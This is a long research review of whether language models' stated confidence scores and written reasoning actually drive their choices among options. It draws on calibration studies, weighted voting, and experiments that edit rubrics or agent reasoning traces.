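Suppose a model rates four options in separate conversations and gives A 90%, B 90%, C 70% and D 60%. The scores add up to 310%, although only one option can be right. Dividing each score by 3.1 makes them add up to 100% (29%, 29%, 23% and 19%), but A and B are still tied. If the model then answers B, the scores can account for its rejecting C and D, but not for its preferring B to A.

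Real totals can be just as high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate each option in turn on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and always listed all four options. They collected three kinds of confidence: a percentage, a phrase on a seven-step scale, and the probability of the token "true" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

When the answer appeared in the user's turn, the six open models' average total confidence across the four options ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the kind of confidence. When it appeared in the model's own turn, the range was about 198% to 315%. The highest totals, 243% and 315%, must be for percentages, because percentages differed by an average of 18 points between the two turns. Those totals average about 61 points per option in the user's turn and 79 in the model's own, while a well-calibrated average would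 be 25. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also gave percentages 11 points higher when the answer appeared as its own.

High totals don't necessarily spoil a ranking, since adding 50 points to every option would leave the order unchanged. But scores can't go above 100, so inflation pushes the better options together at the top of the scale. Models also use few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across a whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. A model that gives 95 to most of the plausible answers will often give two options the same score.

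Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect options together and saw no clear separation. When they took the option with the highest token probability as the answer, the same models got between 58% and 83% of the questions right. The scores may still contain the information used in these choices, because the plots pool all the questions. A right answer on a hard question can score 70 while a wrong answer on an easy question scores 75, even if the right answer has the top score on both questions. The article does not report how often the right answer had the top score.

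A score given in isolation is also hard to interpret. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, note that scores of 0.91 and 0.86 support different conclusions depending on whether the other candidates score near 0.9 or near 0.2. They therefore adjust each score using its rank and its distance from the highest score, and an outside solver then selects the answer. Their scores come from token probabilities, but the same problem applies to stated ones. A model asked "How likely is A to be right?" can give a high number because A sounds reasonable, before it has properly considered whether B sounds better.

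Models can be inconsistent even about a statement and its opposite. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by 12 points on average. In 57 of 480 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 50%, so the model in effect accepted or rejected both statements. When exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's separate "yes" probabilities for the labels added up to 114% on average, and they differed by about 9 points from the probabilities it gave when choosing among the labels directly. Consistency may be improving, since Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent about a statement and its opposite.

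### How own-answer inflation can create a match

The own-answer effect could inflate the match rate. Suppose a model would score A at 70 and B at 60 before answering, but a random draw makes it answer B. If someone then asks for scores, B is now the model's own answer, and an 18-point increase raises it to 78, above A. The override is then counted as a match.

The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's own turn as its answer, so the scores of all four could rise. In normal use, only the option the model chose appears there, so a match rate based on scores collected after the answer would partly measure the effect of having chosen. That effect may not depend entirely on whose turn the answer is in, since confidence also fell when researchers replaced a model's original answer with another one in the model's own turn.

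Asking for the scores before the answer, or in a conversation that doesn't contain the answer, avoids this problem. Scores collected after the answer would still be useful for comparison. If the match rate were much higher with those scores, that would be evidence that the choice had influenced them.

### Asking for one distribution over all the options

A model can avoid impossible totals if it scores all the options together and has to make the scores add up to 100%. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared this method with two other prompts. One asked for an answer and a single confidence score, and the other asked for the two best guesses with a probability for each. The paper illustrates the weakness of the two-guess prompt with a reply whose probabilities total 110%. When the scores had to add up to 100%, the model reasoned about all the possible answers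 and gave each one a probability, and a program then took the highest-scored option as the model's answer.

The table gives averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions. The calibration error is the ECE, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, no confidence requested | Accuracy, single score | Accuracy, distribution | Calibration error, single score | Calibration error, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
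| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 53.5% | 54.5% | 0.425 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.5% | 0.313 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 72.0% | 71.4% | 0.263 | 0.136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 66.3% | 65.6% | 0.241 | 0.143 |

Asking for a distribution instead of a single score cut the calibration error by 41% to 52% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better. For GPT-4.1, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

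Much of the improvement in calibration came from making the probabilities add up to 1. When Wang, Ma and Liu dropped the instruction to do this, GPT-4.1's calibration error rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When a program then divided each score by the total, the error fell to 0.109, lower than with the instruction. Qwen3-4B's error followed the same pattern, rising from 0.202 to 0.391 and then falling to 0.145.

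Dividing every score by the same total can't change which option is highest, so GPT-4.1's accuracy was 69.7% both before and after. A fixed total makes a 70 on one question more comparable with a 70 on another, but it doesn't break a tie or correct a wrong ranking. The distribution prompt can only help with ties and wrong rankings if it makes the model compare the options as it scores them. It probably does to some extent, since the model has to take points from one option to give them to another.

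Telling a model to make its scores add up to 100% doesn't always work either. In Duan and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-4B had an average Brier score of 4.29 on one question set when it answered without reasoning. A Brier score can't be higher than 2 if the probabilities add up to 100%, so some of the model's totals must have been far above 100%. With reasoning, its average on the same questions was 0.10.

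Wang, Ma and Liu's results don't show how often a model chooses the option it scores highest, because the program always picked that option for the model. GPT-4.1's top-scored options were right as often as its ordinary answers (71.4%), which is encouraging, but the two methods could have been right on different questions. A proper test would ask the model for its distribution of scores and then let it choose freely. Long reasoning before the scores would complicate this test, since the model may have already settled on an answer when it writes them.

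### Repeated choices and stated distributions

A choice tells us less than a distribution, which also describes the options not chosen. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) show how large this difference can be in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B which of 300 US airports a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly to. The question is about preferences, so it has no correct answer.

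At a temperature of 0.2, the model answered Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate conversations. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0, the model answered O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the other 3%. When the researchers instead asked for a probability for each airport, the stated distributions covered about 35 destinations. At the lower temperature, the top five received 58% of the probability.

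These results show that the model doesn't choose by sampling from its stated distribution. No airport could have received more than 58% on average, so sampling would have produced O'Hare in at most about 58% of the conversations. The results are consistent with a model that always picks its top-scored option, because such a model would name the same airport every time. The comparison doesn't report whether O'Hare had the highest stated probability. If it did, the choices and the scores agree on the top airport and differ only in how much information they give about the others.

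Stated probabilities were also a poor substitute for actual choices in a study of consumer demand. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the choice probabilities recovered from a model's tokens with those the model stated when asked directly. The stated probabilities produced a markedly different demand curve. The paper suggests that models may be unable to put their choice probabilities into words, just as people struggle to say exactly how strongly they prefer one product to another.

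A single override may be due to chance in sampling, so repeating the choice also helps to interpret it. If a model states 70% for A but answers B every time, its scores and its choice really do conflict. How often they conflict may depend on the gap between the two highest scores.

### Letting the scores decide from outside

Stated scores can improve the final answer even if the model never uses them to choose. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) modified self-consistency, a common technique in which a program samples several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning, and takes the most frequent one. They had the model rate each answer after giving it, and the program gave more weight to answers with higher ratings. The model rated only the answer it had just given, rather than every option.

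If *c* is the rating of an answer, its weight in the vote is proportional to

e^(*c*/*T*)

where *T* sets how much the ratings matter. Suppose three samples answer 12 with ratings of 40, and two answer 15 with ratings of 90. A simple vote picks 12. With *T* = 50, the two votes for 15 receive 64% of the total weight, so 15 wins. With *T* = 200, the ratings make less difference and 12 wins again. The researchers tuned *T* for each model and kind of confidence on a tenth of the questions.

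In a test of nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions, ten answers weighted by stated scores from 0 to 100 were as accurate as about 14 unweighted ones. Weighting by the probability that the model assigned to its answer being correct worked better, making ten answers as accurate as almost 19 unweighted ones. The accuracy gains over ten unweighted answers were small, at 0.4% in relative terms for stated scores and 1.1% for the probability.

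Good calibration did not predict which kind of confidence would help. The best-calibrated kind, in which the model rated its answer 0 or 1, helped least. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why with an example in which a model gets one group of questions right 95% of the time and another group 5% of the time. If the model gives 95% confidence to every answer in the first group and 5% to every answer in the second, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

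They therefore took pairs of sampled answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and checked which had the higher score. The right answer had the higher stated score in 56.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It had the higher probability of being correct in 62.3%. Stated scores therefore give only a little information about which of a model's own answers is better, and a model that chose strictly by them would often pick the worse one.

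The success of weighted voting doesn't show that a model uses its scores when it chooses. The model rated each answer after producing it, without seeing the ratings of the other answers, and a program counted the votes to pick the winner. If anything, the improvement over a simple count suggests that the first answers did not make full use of what the model could work out about them. But the model could review its finished reasoning when it rated an answer, so some of that information may not have been available when it was choosing.

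## How large a lead must be to settle the choice

If a model scores A at 90 and B at 5 but answers B, it has clearly overridden its scores. If the scores are 48 and 46, answering B hardly contradicts them. A model might follow either of two simple rules, which treat the size of the lead very differently.

Under a strict rule, the model always picks the option with the highest score, so a lead of one point settles the choice as firmly as a lead of 90. Under a graded rule, the model picks the top-scored option more reliably as its lead grows. For two options, the graded rule can take this form:

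P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)/T))

Here sA and sB are the scores of options A and B, and T, measured in the same points, sets how large a lead must be to make a difference. With an illustrative T of 20, a 10-point lead gives A about a 62% chance of being chosen, a 40-point lead gives 88%, and a 60-point lead gives 95%.

| Lead of A over B | Strict rule | Graded rule, T = 5 | Graded rule, T = 20 | Scores ignored, no other preference |
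|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100% | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| 40 points | 100% | Over 99% | 88% | 50% |
| 60 points | 100% | Over 99% | 95% | 50% |

As T shrinks towards zero, the graded rule turns into the strict one. As T grows very large, the model behaves as if it ignored its scores. Rearranging the formula shows that A must lead by T × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points to be chosen with probability *p*. For a 95% chance, the lead must be 59 points if T is 20, but only 15 if T is 5. For a 99% chance, it must be 92 or 23 points, respectively. The lead needed to settle a choice therefore depends on both the model and how reliable the choice has to be.

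With more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(*s*/T), where *s* is its score. For the scores A 70, B 20, C 5 and D 5, a model with T = 20 would answer A about 86% of the time and B about 7% of the time, so an occasional answer of B would be consistent with the rule.

### Plotting choices against leads

To find out which rule fits, a researcher could collect option scores for many questions and plot how often the model chooses A at each value of A's lead over B. The strict rule would produce a jump from 0% when B leads to 100% when A leads. The graded rule would produce an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at a lead of zero. A model whose choices had nothing to do with its scores would produce a flat line. A preference for whichever option comes first would shift the curve sideways, so the researcher should ask each question in both orders.

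An S-shaped curve could still mean either that the model chooses partly at random or that it applies the strict rule to an internal preference that its written scores reflect imprecisely. In the second case, the model will sometimes prefer B internally even when its written scores put A 10 points ahead.

Repeating each question helps to show whether a model chooses at random or has fixed preferences that it reports imprecisely. Suppose option A leads option B by 10 points of stated confidence on every question, and the model chooses A 62% of the time. If it chooses at random, it should choose A in about 62% of the repeats of each question. If its preferences are fixed but its reports are imprecise, it should choose A every time on about 62% of the questions and B every time on the rest. Neither result would show that the scores caused the choice.

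No known experiment varies the lead between stated option scores and measures when the choice changes, so there is no established cut-off above which a lead settles the choice. Kumaran and colleagues estimated a 77% indifference point for GPT-4o, but this is a level of confidence in one answer, not a lead between two options. RiskEval's thresholds, which come from the penalty for an error, are not leads between options either.

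### Small leads when the odds are known

The closest evidence on stated leads comes from 100 questions for which Duan and colleagues could calculate the correct probability of each of four labels. The right choice was the most likely label, whose true probability averaged 35.6%. The other three labels shared the remaining 64.4%, so the runner-up averaged at least 21.5%, and the top label's true lead over it averaged at most 14 points.

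Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned before replying, wrote probabilities that were off by 0.06 percentage points on average and chose the most likely label all 100 times. A graded rule with T = 20 would pick the top label 40% of the time if it led three equal rivals by 14 points. Qwen's choices on this task were much closer to the strict rule.

This task makes it unusually easy to follow a small lead. The model could calculate the probabilities in its reasoning trace and use them for both the choice and the scores. It can't do that when it is unsure of a fact, and a 14-point lead may mean much less in that case. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the most likely label on only 66 of the questions, and its written probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average. Errors of that size could easily reorder options this close together, so the published averages don't show whether its wrong choices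 followed its own scores or went against them.

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing them, also chose the most likely label all 100 times. It gave that label an average probability of 89%, which implies an average lead of at least 79 points. Qwen made the same choices with small leads, so a cut-off of 50 points would count most of Jev's choices as settled and most of Qwen's as open.

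### Varying the evidence for two options

Token confidence also has a lead, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for tokens A and B before they are converted to probabilities. If the program running the model samples between the two tokens, the graded rule holds exactly for this difference, with the sampling temperature as T. If it uses greedy decoding, the strict rule holds. The program's settings therefore determine which rule applies to token scores, whereas applying either rule to stated scores is a hypothesis about the model's behaviour.

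*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the token lead follows the strength of the evidence. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that accepts images, saw two patches of visual noise and had to say which had the higher contrast. The researchers varied the difference in contrast from barely noticeable to obvious. In another task, the model had to say which city had more people in each of 50,000 pairs of cities with populations above one million.

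In the contrast task, the model's choices followed an S-shaped curve, and its token lead grew roughly in proportion to the difference in contrast. Among pairs with a similar difference in contrast, answers with a larger token lead were more likely to be correct, so the lead also carried information about individual images.

The city task was much harder for the model, which got 61.8% of the pairs right. The model also favoured option A. On Kumaran and colleagues' fitted curve, it would choose A about 83% of the time when city A was twice as large, and about 45% of the time when city B was twice as large. Yet the token lead was again larger for answers that were more likely to be correct, even among pairs with similar population ratios.

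The city result shows that an S-shaped curve can appear even when choices follow the strict rule. The researchers took each answer from the sign of the token lead, so the strict rule applied by definition. The same choices still shift very gradually with the population ratio, because the ratio is only a rough guide to what the model recalls about two cities. Stated scores could be a similarly rough guide to the preferences behind a model's choices.

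The researchers tested abstention only in the contrast task. They showed Qwen its earlier answer and told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its original answers. The size of its token lead predicted abstention better than the difference in contrast did (AUROC 0.84 vs. 0.80).

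Kumaran and colleagues describe this behaviour as near-optimal, which is fair for how Qwen ranked its answers. In 91.6% of trials, its decision matched that of a rule that abstains on the smallest token leads, while two unrelated rules with the same abstention rate would agree in about 78%. But Qwen's cut-off was far from optimal for the 60% threshold, because 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. The researchers chose that threshold because the model kept nearly every answer under laxer prompts and abstained on nearly every question under stricter ones.

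### Answers that change when the options move

Reordering the options tests whether a lead survives a change that should make no difference. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did this with twelve models, most of them designed to return decisions instead of text. One test used BBQ, a set of three-option questions about social stereotypes. They asked each question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. The swap changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model and the category of question.

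Eight of the models supplied a confidence value, which came from either the model's own decision interface or the token probabilities of the option letters, not from a confidence the model stated. In 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was lower on answers that changed between the two orders than on those that didn't, with a median gap of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, Jev switched from "Can't be determined" to "the physician" with confidences of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, it chose "the physician" in both orders with confidences of 0.94 and 0.92.

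A modest boost from an option's position would produce this pattern. A boost of 10 points can reverse a lead of 5 but not a lead of 50. However, some position effects are much larger. Laya, a small open decision model, gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83 when that option came first, then gave "rich people" 0.84 when the order was reversed. The first option led by more than 60 points both times, so a large lead in one order can mostly reflect a preference for a position.

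These results can't establish a cut-off either. The two models whose answers changed most often gave no confidence values, and the values from the others don't all measure the lead. In Laya's first answer above, the top probability was 0.83 and the lead was 0.68, but the reported confidence was 0.52, because Laya's confidence score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

The lead a choice needs also depends on what changes between runs. A lead that is large enough when a question is rerun may be too small when its options are reordered. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran ten of their model set-ups with the questions shuffled but the options in the same order, only 0.52% of the matched BBQ decisions changed. Across all the datasets, none of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed.

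### Why stated leads often say little

Stated scores tend to bunch together, often near the top of the scale. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small commercial models make 2,100 yes-or-no judgments about whether students had shown they understood a mathematical idea. After each judgment, the model stated the probability that it was correct, from 0 to 100. Three expert raters also judged every case.

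| Model | Accuracy | Different confidence values used | Mean confidence, raters unanimous | Mean confidence, raters split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 3 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 13 | 90.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 36 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

Gemini's confidence dropped by only 1.4 points on the cases that divided the experts, although it got about one judgment in ten wrong overall. Claude's scores predicted correctness much better, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.68 for Gemini.

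These are single scores for a chosen answer, so the study doesn't measure leads. But if a model scored options separately, similar bunching would leave most plausible options tied or a few points apart. With T = 20, a 3-point lead would raise the chance of choosing the higher-scored option only from 50% to 54%. A researcher would need a very large number of questions to detect that difference.

If the scores must add up to 100, bunching produces large leads instead. A score of 99 for "yes" leaves 1 for "no", a lead of 98 points. A model that scored its answers as Gemini did would have a lead close to 98 on almost every question, whether its answer was right or wrong. In both formats the leads barely vary, so nearly all the points on the plot fall in the same place and no curve can be fitted to them. A useful experiment needs questions that produce a wide range of leads, and a model that uses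 enough of the scale to express them.

Similar scores can also mean very different things in different models. Burleigh looked for the confidence level below which a small model should pass a judgment to a larger one, balancing cost against accuracy. The best level was 77 for Claude and 80 for GPT, but Claude passed on 7% of its judgments at that level and GPT passed on 47%. For Gemini, the best level was 99. A lead is calculated from two scores, so its meaning probably varies between models too.

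### Asking a model for its own lead

Another approach is to ask the model how close the decision was. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, as part of a benchmark that tests whether models can describe their own behaviour. For BBQ questions, seven open models estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in probability between their two most likely answers. In a companion task, they named the second most likely answer. The researchers calculated the true values from the token probabilities of the answer letters.

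An estimate's score is one minus its squared error, so an estimate of 0.5 when the true lead is 0.8 scores 0.91. A program that gives the same estimate for every question can score well if the leads don't vary much. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess, so a positive result means that the model's estimates contain some information about which of its decisions were close.

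The paper combines the lead estimate and the second-choice task into one result. Adding that result to those of the benchmark's nine other tasks lowered every model's average by 0.008 to 0.040. If all ten tasks are weighted equally, as in the paper's averaging formula, these drops imply that every model did worse than a constant guess on the combined task, by roughly 0.02 to 0.33.

Zeng and colleagues instead argue that the drops occur because constant guesses already do fairly well on this task, leaving a model little room to gain. That can't be the full explanation for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average was already below zero (−0.007), so a small positive result would have raised it, but it fell to −0.020.

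The combined figure doesn't show whether the models were bad at estimating their leads, naming their second choices, or both. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the true lead came from a prompt that asked for a single letter, whereas the models wrote some reasoning before estimating it. Reasoning can change how close a decision is, so a model could accurately estimate the lead it had after reasoning and still score badly.

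## Whether rewriting the scores or the reasoning changes the answer

Swapping two options' scores just before the model answers would test more directly whether the scores cause its choice, which a plot of choices against score leads can't show. No published experiment appears to have tried this. The closest evidence comes from changing other text a model has written, such as a grading checklist or the reasoning behind a move in a game.

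### Changing or removing confidence numbers

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model graded an answer from 0 to 5 after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an earlier judge. That grade was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. An intermediate condition separated the effect of the number from that of the wording around it. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. So a number in the context can influence the next number a model writes, although the model in this study had no options to choose between.

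The opposite approach is to remove the scores. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for stated confidence on eight tasks and found no change in accuracy. This is only limited evidence that written scores don't normally decide the answer, because individual answers can change while accuracy stays level, and a score that comes after the answer couldn't affect it anyway. The study also found that changing the tone of the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token confidence, so stated scores can rise without a matching change in the probabilities behind the answer.

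Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, edited the confidence scores in training data. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions with a reasoning trace and a confidence score, then replaced each score with an estimate from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. For example, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the correct answer was Glasgow. The researchers changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the rest of the reply unchanged. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 replies edited this way.

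On three other sets of factual questions, the resulting model had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, compared with 0.522 for a model trained without the edits. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 28.0% and 28.1%. The similar accuracy is limited evidence about how stated scores usually affect answers, because the training data paired the old answers with new scores, which taught the model to change its scores but keep its answers.

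Xi and colleagues also tested a training method that adjusts only the final confidence score. About 22% of replies also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28.0% of those the two scores differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. After that training, the model was therefore not just copying its earlier score into the final one.

### Editing a checklist before the grade

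*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether a model's decision follows the text it has just written. In its tasks, the text determines the correct decision, so each edit to the text has one correct result. In one task, the model reads a student's chemistry answer, marks each item of a rubric true or false, and gives a grade equal to the number of true items.

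In one example, a student explains why it takes more energy to remove each successive electron from silicon. Qwen3 8B marks seven of the eight rubric items true and writes a grade of 7. The researchers then change one item, on whether the student correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from true to false. They show the model the same question with the edited checklist as the start of its own reply, ending at the words "Final grade". The model writes 6, as the edited list requires, even though the changed mark is wrong and the model can still see the student's answer.

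In the second example, the model marks four checklist items true but writes a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues say the checklist supports that grade, but by their stated rule it should have been 4. When they replace the checklist with the correct one, which has two true items, the model writes 2. This grade fits the edited checklist better than the first grade fitted the model's own.

The other tasks work similarly. To fact-check a claim, the model answers yes-or-no questions about it and then gives a verdict. To check a statement against a table, it writes a database-style query and states the result. To predict what a short Python program returns, it writes an execution trace, which lists the value of each variable line by line.

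Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 235B, using greedy decoding and no extended reasoning. They first checked whether each decision matched the model's own text, then edited the text and checked again. The table gives averages over all 12 models.

| Task and benchmark | Text the model writes | Decision matched before the edit | Matched after the edit | Matched both times | Share of the initial matches that also matched after the edit |
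|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading (RiceChem) | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% | 72% |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | Checklist | 70% | 55% | 46% | 65% |
| Checking tables (TabFact) | Query | 29% | 48% | 22% | 75% |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | Execution trace | 46% | 30% | 23% | 49% |

The main result is the gap between how often answers match before the edit and how often they match both before and after it. Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks and a smaller one on TabFact. Averaged across all 12 models, the gap is 18 points for grading, 24 for fact-checking and for program output, and 7 for tables.

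This gap exaggerates how often models ignore an edit, because it can never be negative and ordinary mistakes widen it. Suppose a model always uses its rubric but miscounts at random 20% of the time. Its grade will match the rubric 80% of the time before the edit and 80% after it, but both times on only 64% of questions, which leaves a 16-point gap even though the model never ignored the rubric. Comparing the match rates before and after the edit is fairer. The match rate fell by only 5 points for grading, 15 for fact-checking and 16 for program output, and it rose by 19 for tables. The rise is probably due to how badly the models' answers matched their own queries before the edit.

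### When the model can answer without the text

Models depended less on the text when they could solve the problem without it. In another worked example, a Python function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 returns 8. The researchers change the intermediate value in the trace from 4 to 7, which would make the result 14. But the prompt still contains the code, so a model that can read it can work out 8.

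Stronger models did this more. The gap on this benchmark was 13 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 42 for the 32B version. Qwen3 235B gave the output implied by its own trace 74% of the time, but the one implied by the edited trace only 17% of the time. Grading showed the opposite trend. The largest models had gaps of 6 to 13 points, apparently because they were better at turning a rubric into a grade. Fact-checking resembled the programming task. The models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist, so they could usually answer correctly without following one.

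Ignoring an edited trace can be sensible, since the standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might alter the text, and the edit often contradicted what the model could see. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. One told models to trust the structured text over the original material when the two conflicted, and the other called the text the ultimate truth.

They describe the benefits as limited and inconsistent, which fits the results for the smaller models and the programming task. But on fact-checking, the stronger of the two prompts raised the share of questions matched both times from 50% to 76% for Qwen3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the larger models evidently could follow the edits but did not always do so without that prompt. Qwen3 235B's share fell from 10% to 1%. Its accuracy also fell to zero on a task with two possible verdicts, which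 looks more like a formatting failure than a failure to follow the edits.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing it. But they introduced errors only where the model's text had been right and made corrections only where it had been wrong. The corrections were therefore on questions the model found harder, where it may also have been worse at the final step.

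### Handing over the last step, and training models to follow edits

In another version, the model passed its text to a tool that calculated the decision. This cut the gap to below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, although two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on grading. The size of the improvement on fact-checking is uncertain, because the "before" figures in this comparison go up to 63 points while the main results for the same model show 41.

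With the tool, the model only has to copy the edited text into a request and no longer makes the decision. The near-zero gaps therefore show that most models could read the edits and pass them on, but went wrong when using them to make a decision. In grading, they may simply have miscounted. Somov and colleagues think that capable models predicting program output skipped the trace and worked directly from the code, an option the tool removed.

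Training produced the clearest evidence that a model's decision can agree with its written reasoning without depending on it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to prefer replies that followed the edited text over replies that kept the original decision. On grading, the share of decisions that matched the text both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the model's decisions matched its own unedited checklist 93% of the time, up from 72%, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. But the share that matched both before and after the edit was 29%, slightly below the 31% before training. From the unedited replies alone, the verdict would have appeared to depend on the checklist.

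### What carries over to option scores

Unlike a rubric, where seven true items require a grade of 7, confidence scores of "A 70, B 20" don't require the model to answer A. It could reconsider, or the scores could be rough estimates. A swap test would have a single correct result only if the prompt told the model to choose the option with the highest score. That test would be easier to interpret than the rubric experiment in one respect. A model that ignored the swap would probably not have miscalculated, because finding the largest of four numbers is much easier than tracing a program.

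Multiple-choice questions are more like fact-checking and programming than grading, because the model can usually answer them without reading its scores. If its top two scores were swapped, a capable model would probably ignore the change when it knows the answer, but would be less likely to when it is guessing. An average over all questions would hide that difference, so researchers would need to report results by the size of the gap between the original top two scores. They would also need a control, such as swapping the scores of C and D when neither is the top choice, which should not change the answer.

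An edited score would also misstate what the model had written earlier, as the edited checklists did, since they appeared in the model's own turn. The model might follow such an edit because it generally tends to stay consistent with text that looks like its own, and not because it has a rule for turning scores into choices.

### Changing an agent's reasoning partway through

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured how much easier it is to redirect a model when it is unsure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote a reasoning trace and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the traces at many points, forced an immediate choice and read the probabilities of the four moves. These probabilities are token confidences, and the agent didn't state its confidence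 in its moves.

Across 1,276 decisions, the move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 35% during the first tenth of the trace and 92% during the last quarter. The preferred move stopped changing at what the researchers call the commitment point, which came a median of 49% of the way through the trace. When the agent named its final move in an explicit conclusion, the commitment point had nearly always come first, by a median of 523 tokens.

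The change was gradual. The preferred move switched six times on average before it settled, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance of at least one more switch. Researchers can identify "commitment" only after seeing the rest of the trace, so the label doesn't mean that the agent could no longer switch.

To test that, they inserted a sentence in which the agent says it should double-check, looks at the grid again and declares its second-favourite move correct. They then made the agent choose.

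| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | How often the agent switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time, so the effect came mostly from the sentence's content. A sentence supporting the current favourite raised the favourite's average probability from 76% to 99%. Confidence tends to rise as the trace goes on, and later insertions had less effect. Controlling for position in the trace weakened the correlation between confidence and resistance from −0.42 to −0.18.

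Choices made with high token confidence were therefore somewhat harder to reverse, but one sentence still reversed most of the choices in the top group. Rewriting the option scores might reverse fewer choices, because the model still has to draw a conclusion from "B 70", whereas "The correct move here is left" already states one.

The researchers also transplanted reasoning between decisions, adding the beginning of a trace from one decision to the prompt from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the agent gave the move from the transplanted trace a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made from that prompt. When they used the first 90% of the trace, the longest portion tested, the transplanted reasoning determined the favourite move in 69% of cases.

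The early cuts are harder to interpret because they produced about the same probabilities, even though the eventual move in an ordinary trace has a probability of only about 35% at that stage. The selected pairs may therefore not be typical. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed 5.8% of its choices. Steering its activations towards a chosen move worked no better than adding a random direction, but replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected about a fifth of the choices.

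The agent's reports about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to its left, rarely switched between right and wrong when its preferred move changed. In 682 changes of preference, at least one of six reports switched in only 14 cases. However, the researchers collected the reports separately, and a model can change its preferred move without misreading the grid.

### When text can steer a choice but isn't the usual reason for it

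Suppose the agent settles on "up" halfway through a trace and later writes that up is the correct move. If someone changes that sentence to favour left, the agent may well go left, so the sentence can influence the move. But it didn't change the outcome of the unedited run, because the agent already preferred up and would have gone up if it had stopped before writing the sentence.

Even if the answer changes to match the swapped scores, the model may have written its original scores to match a choice it had already made.

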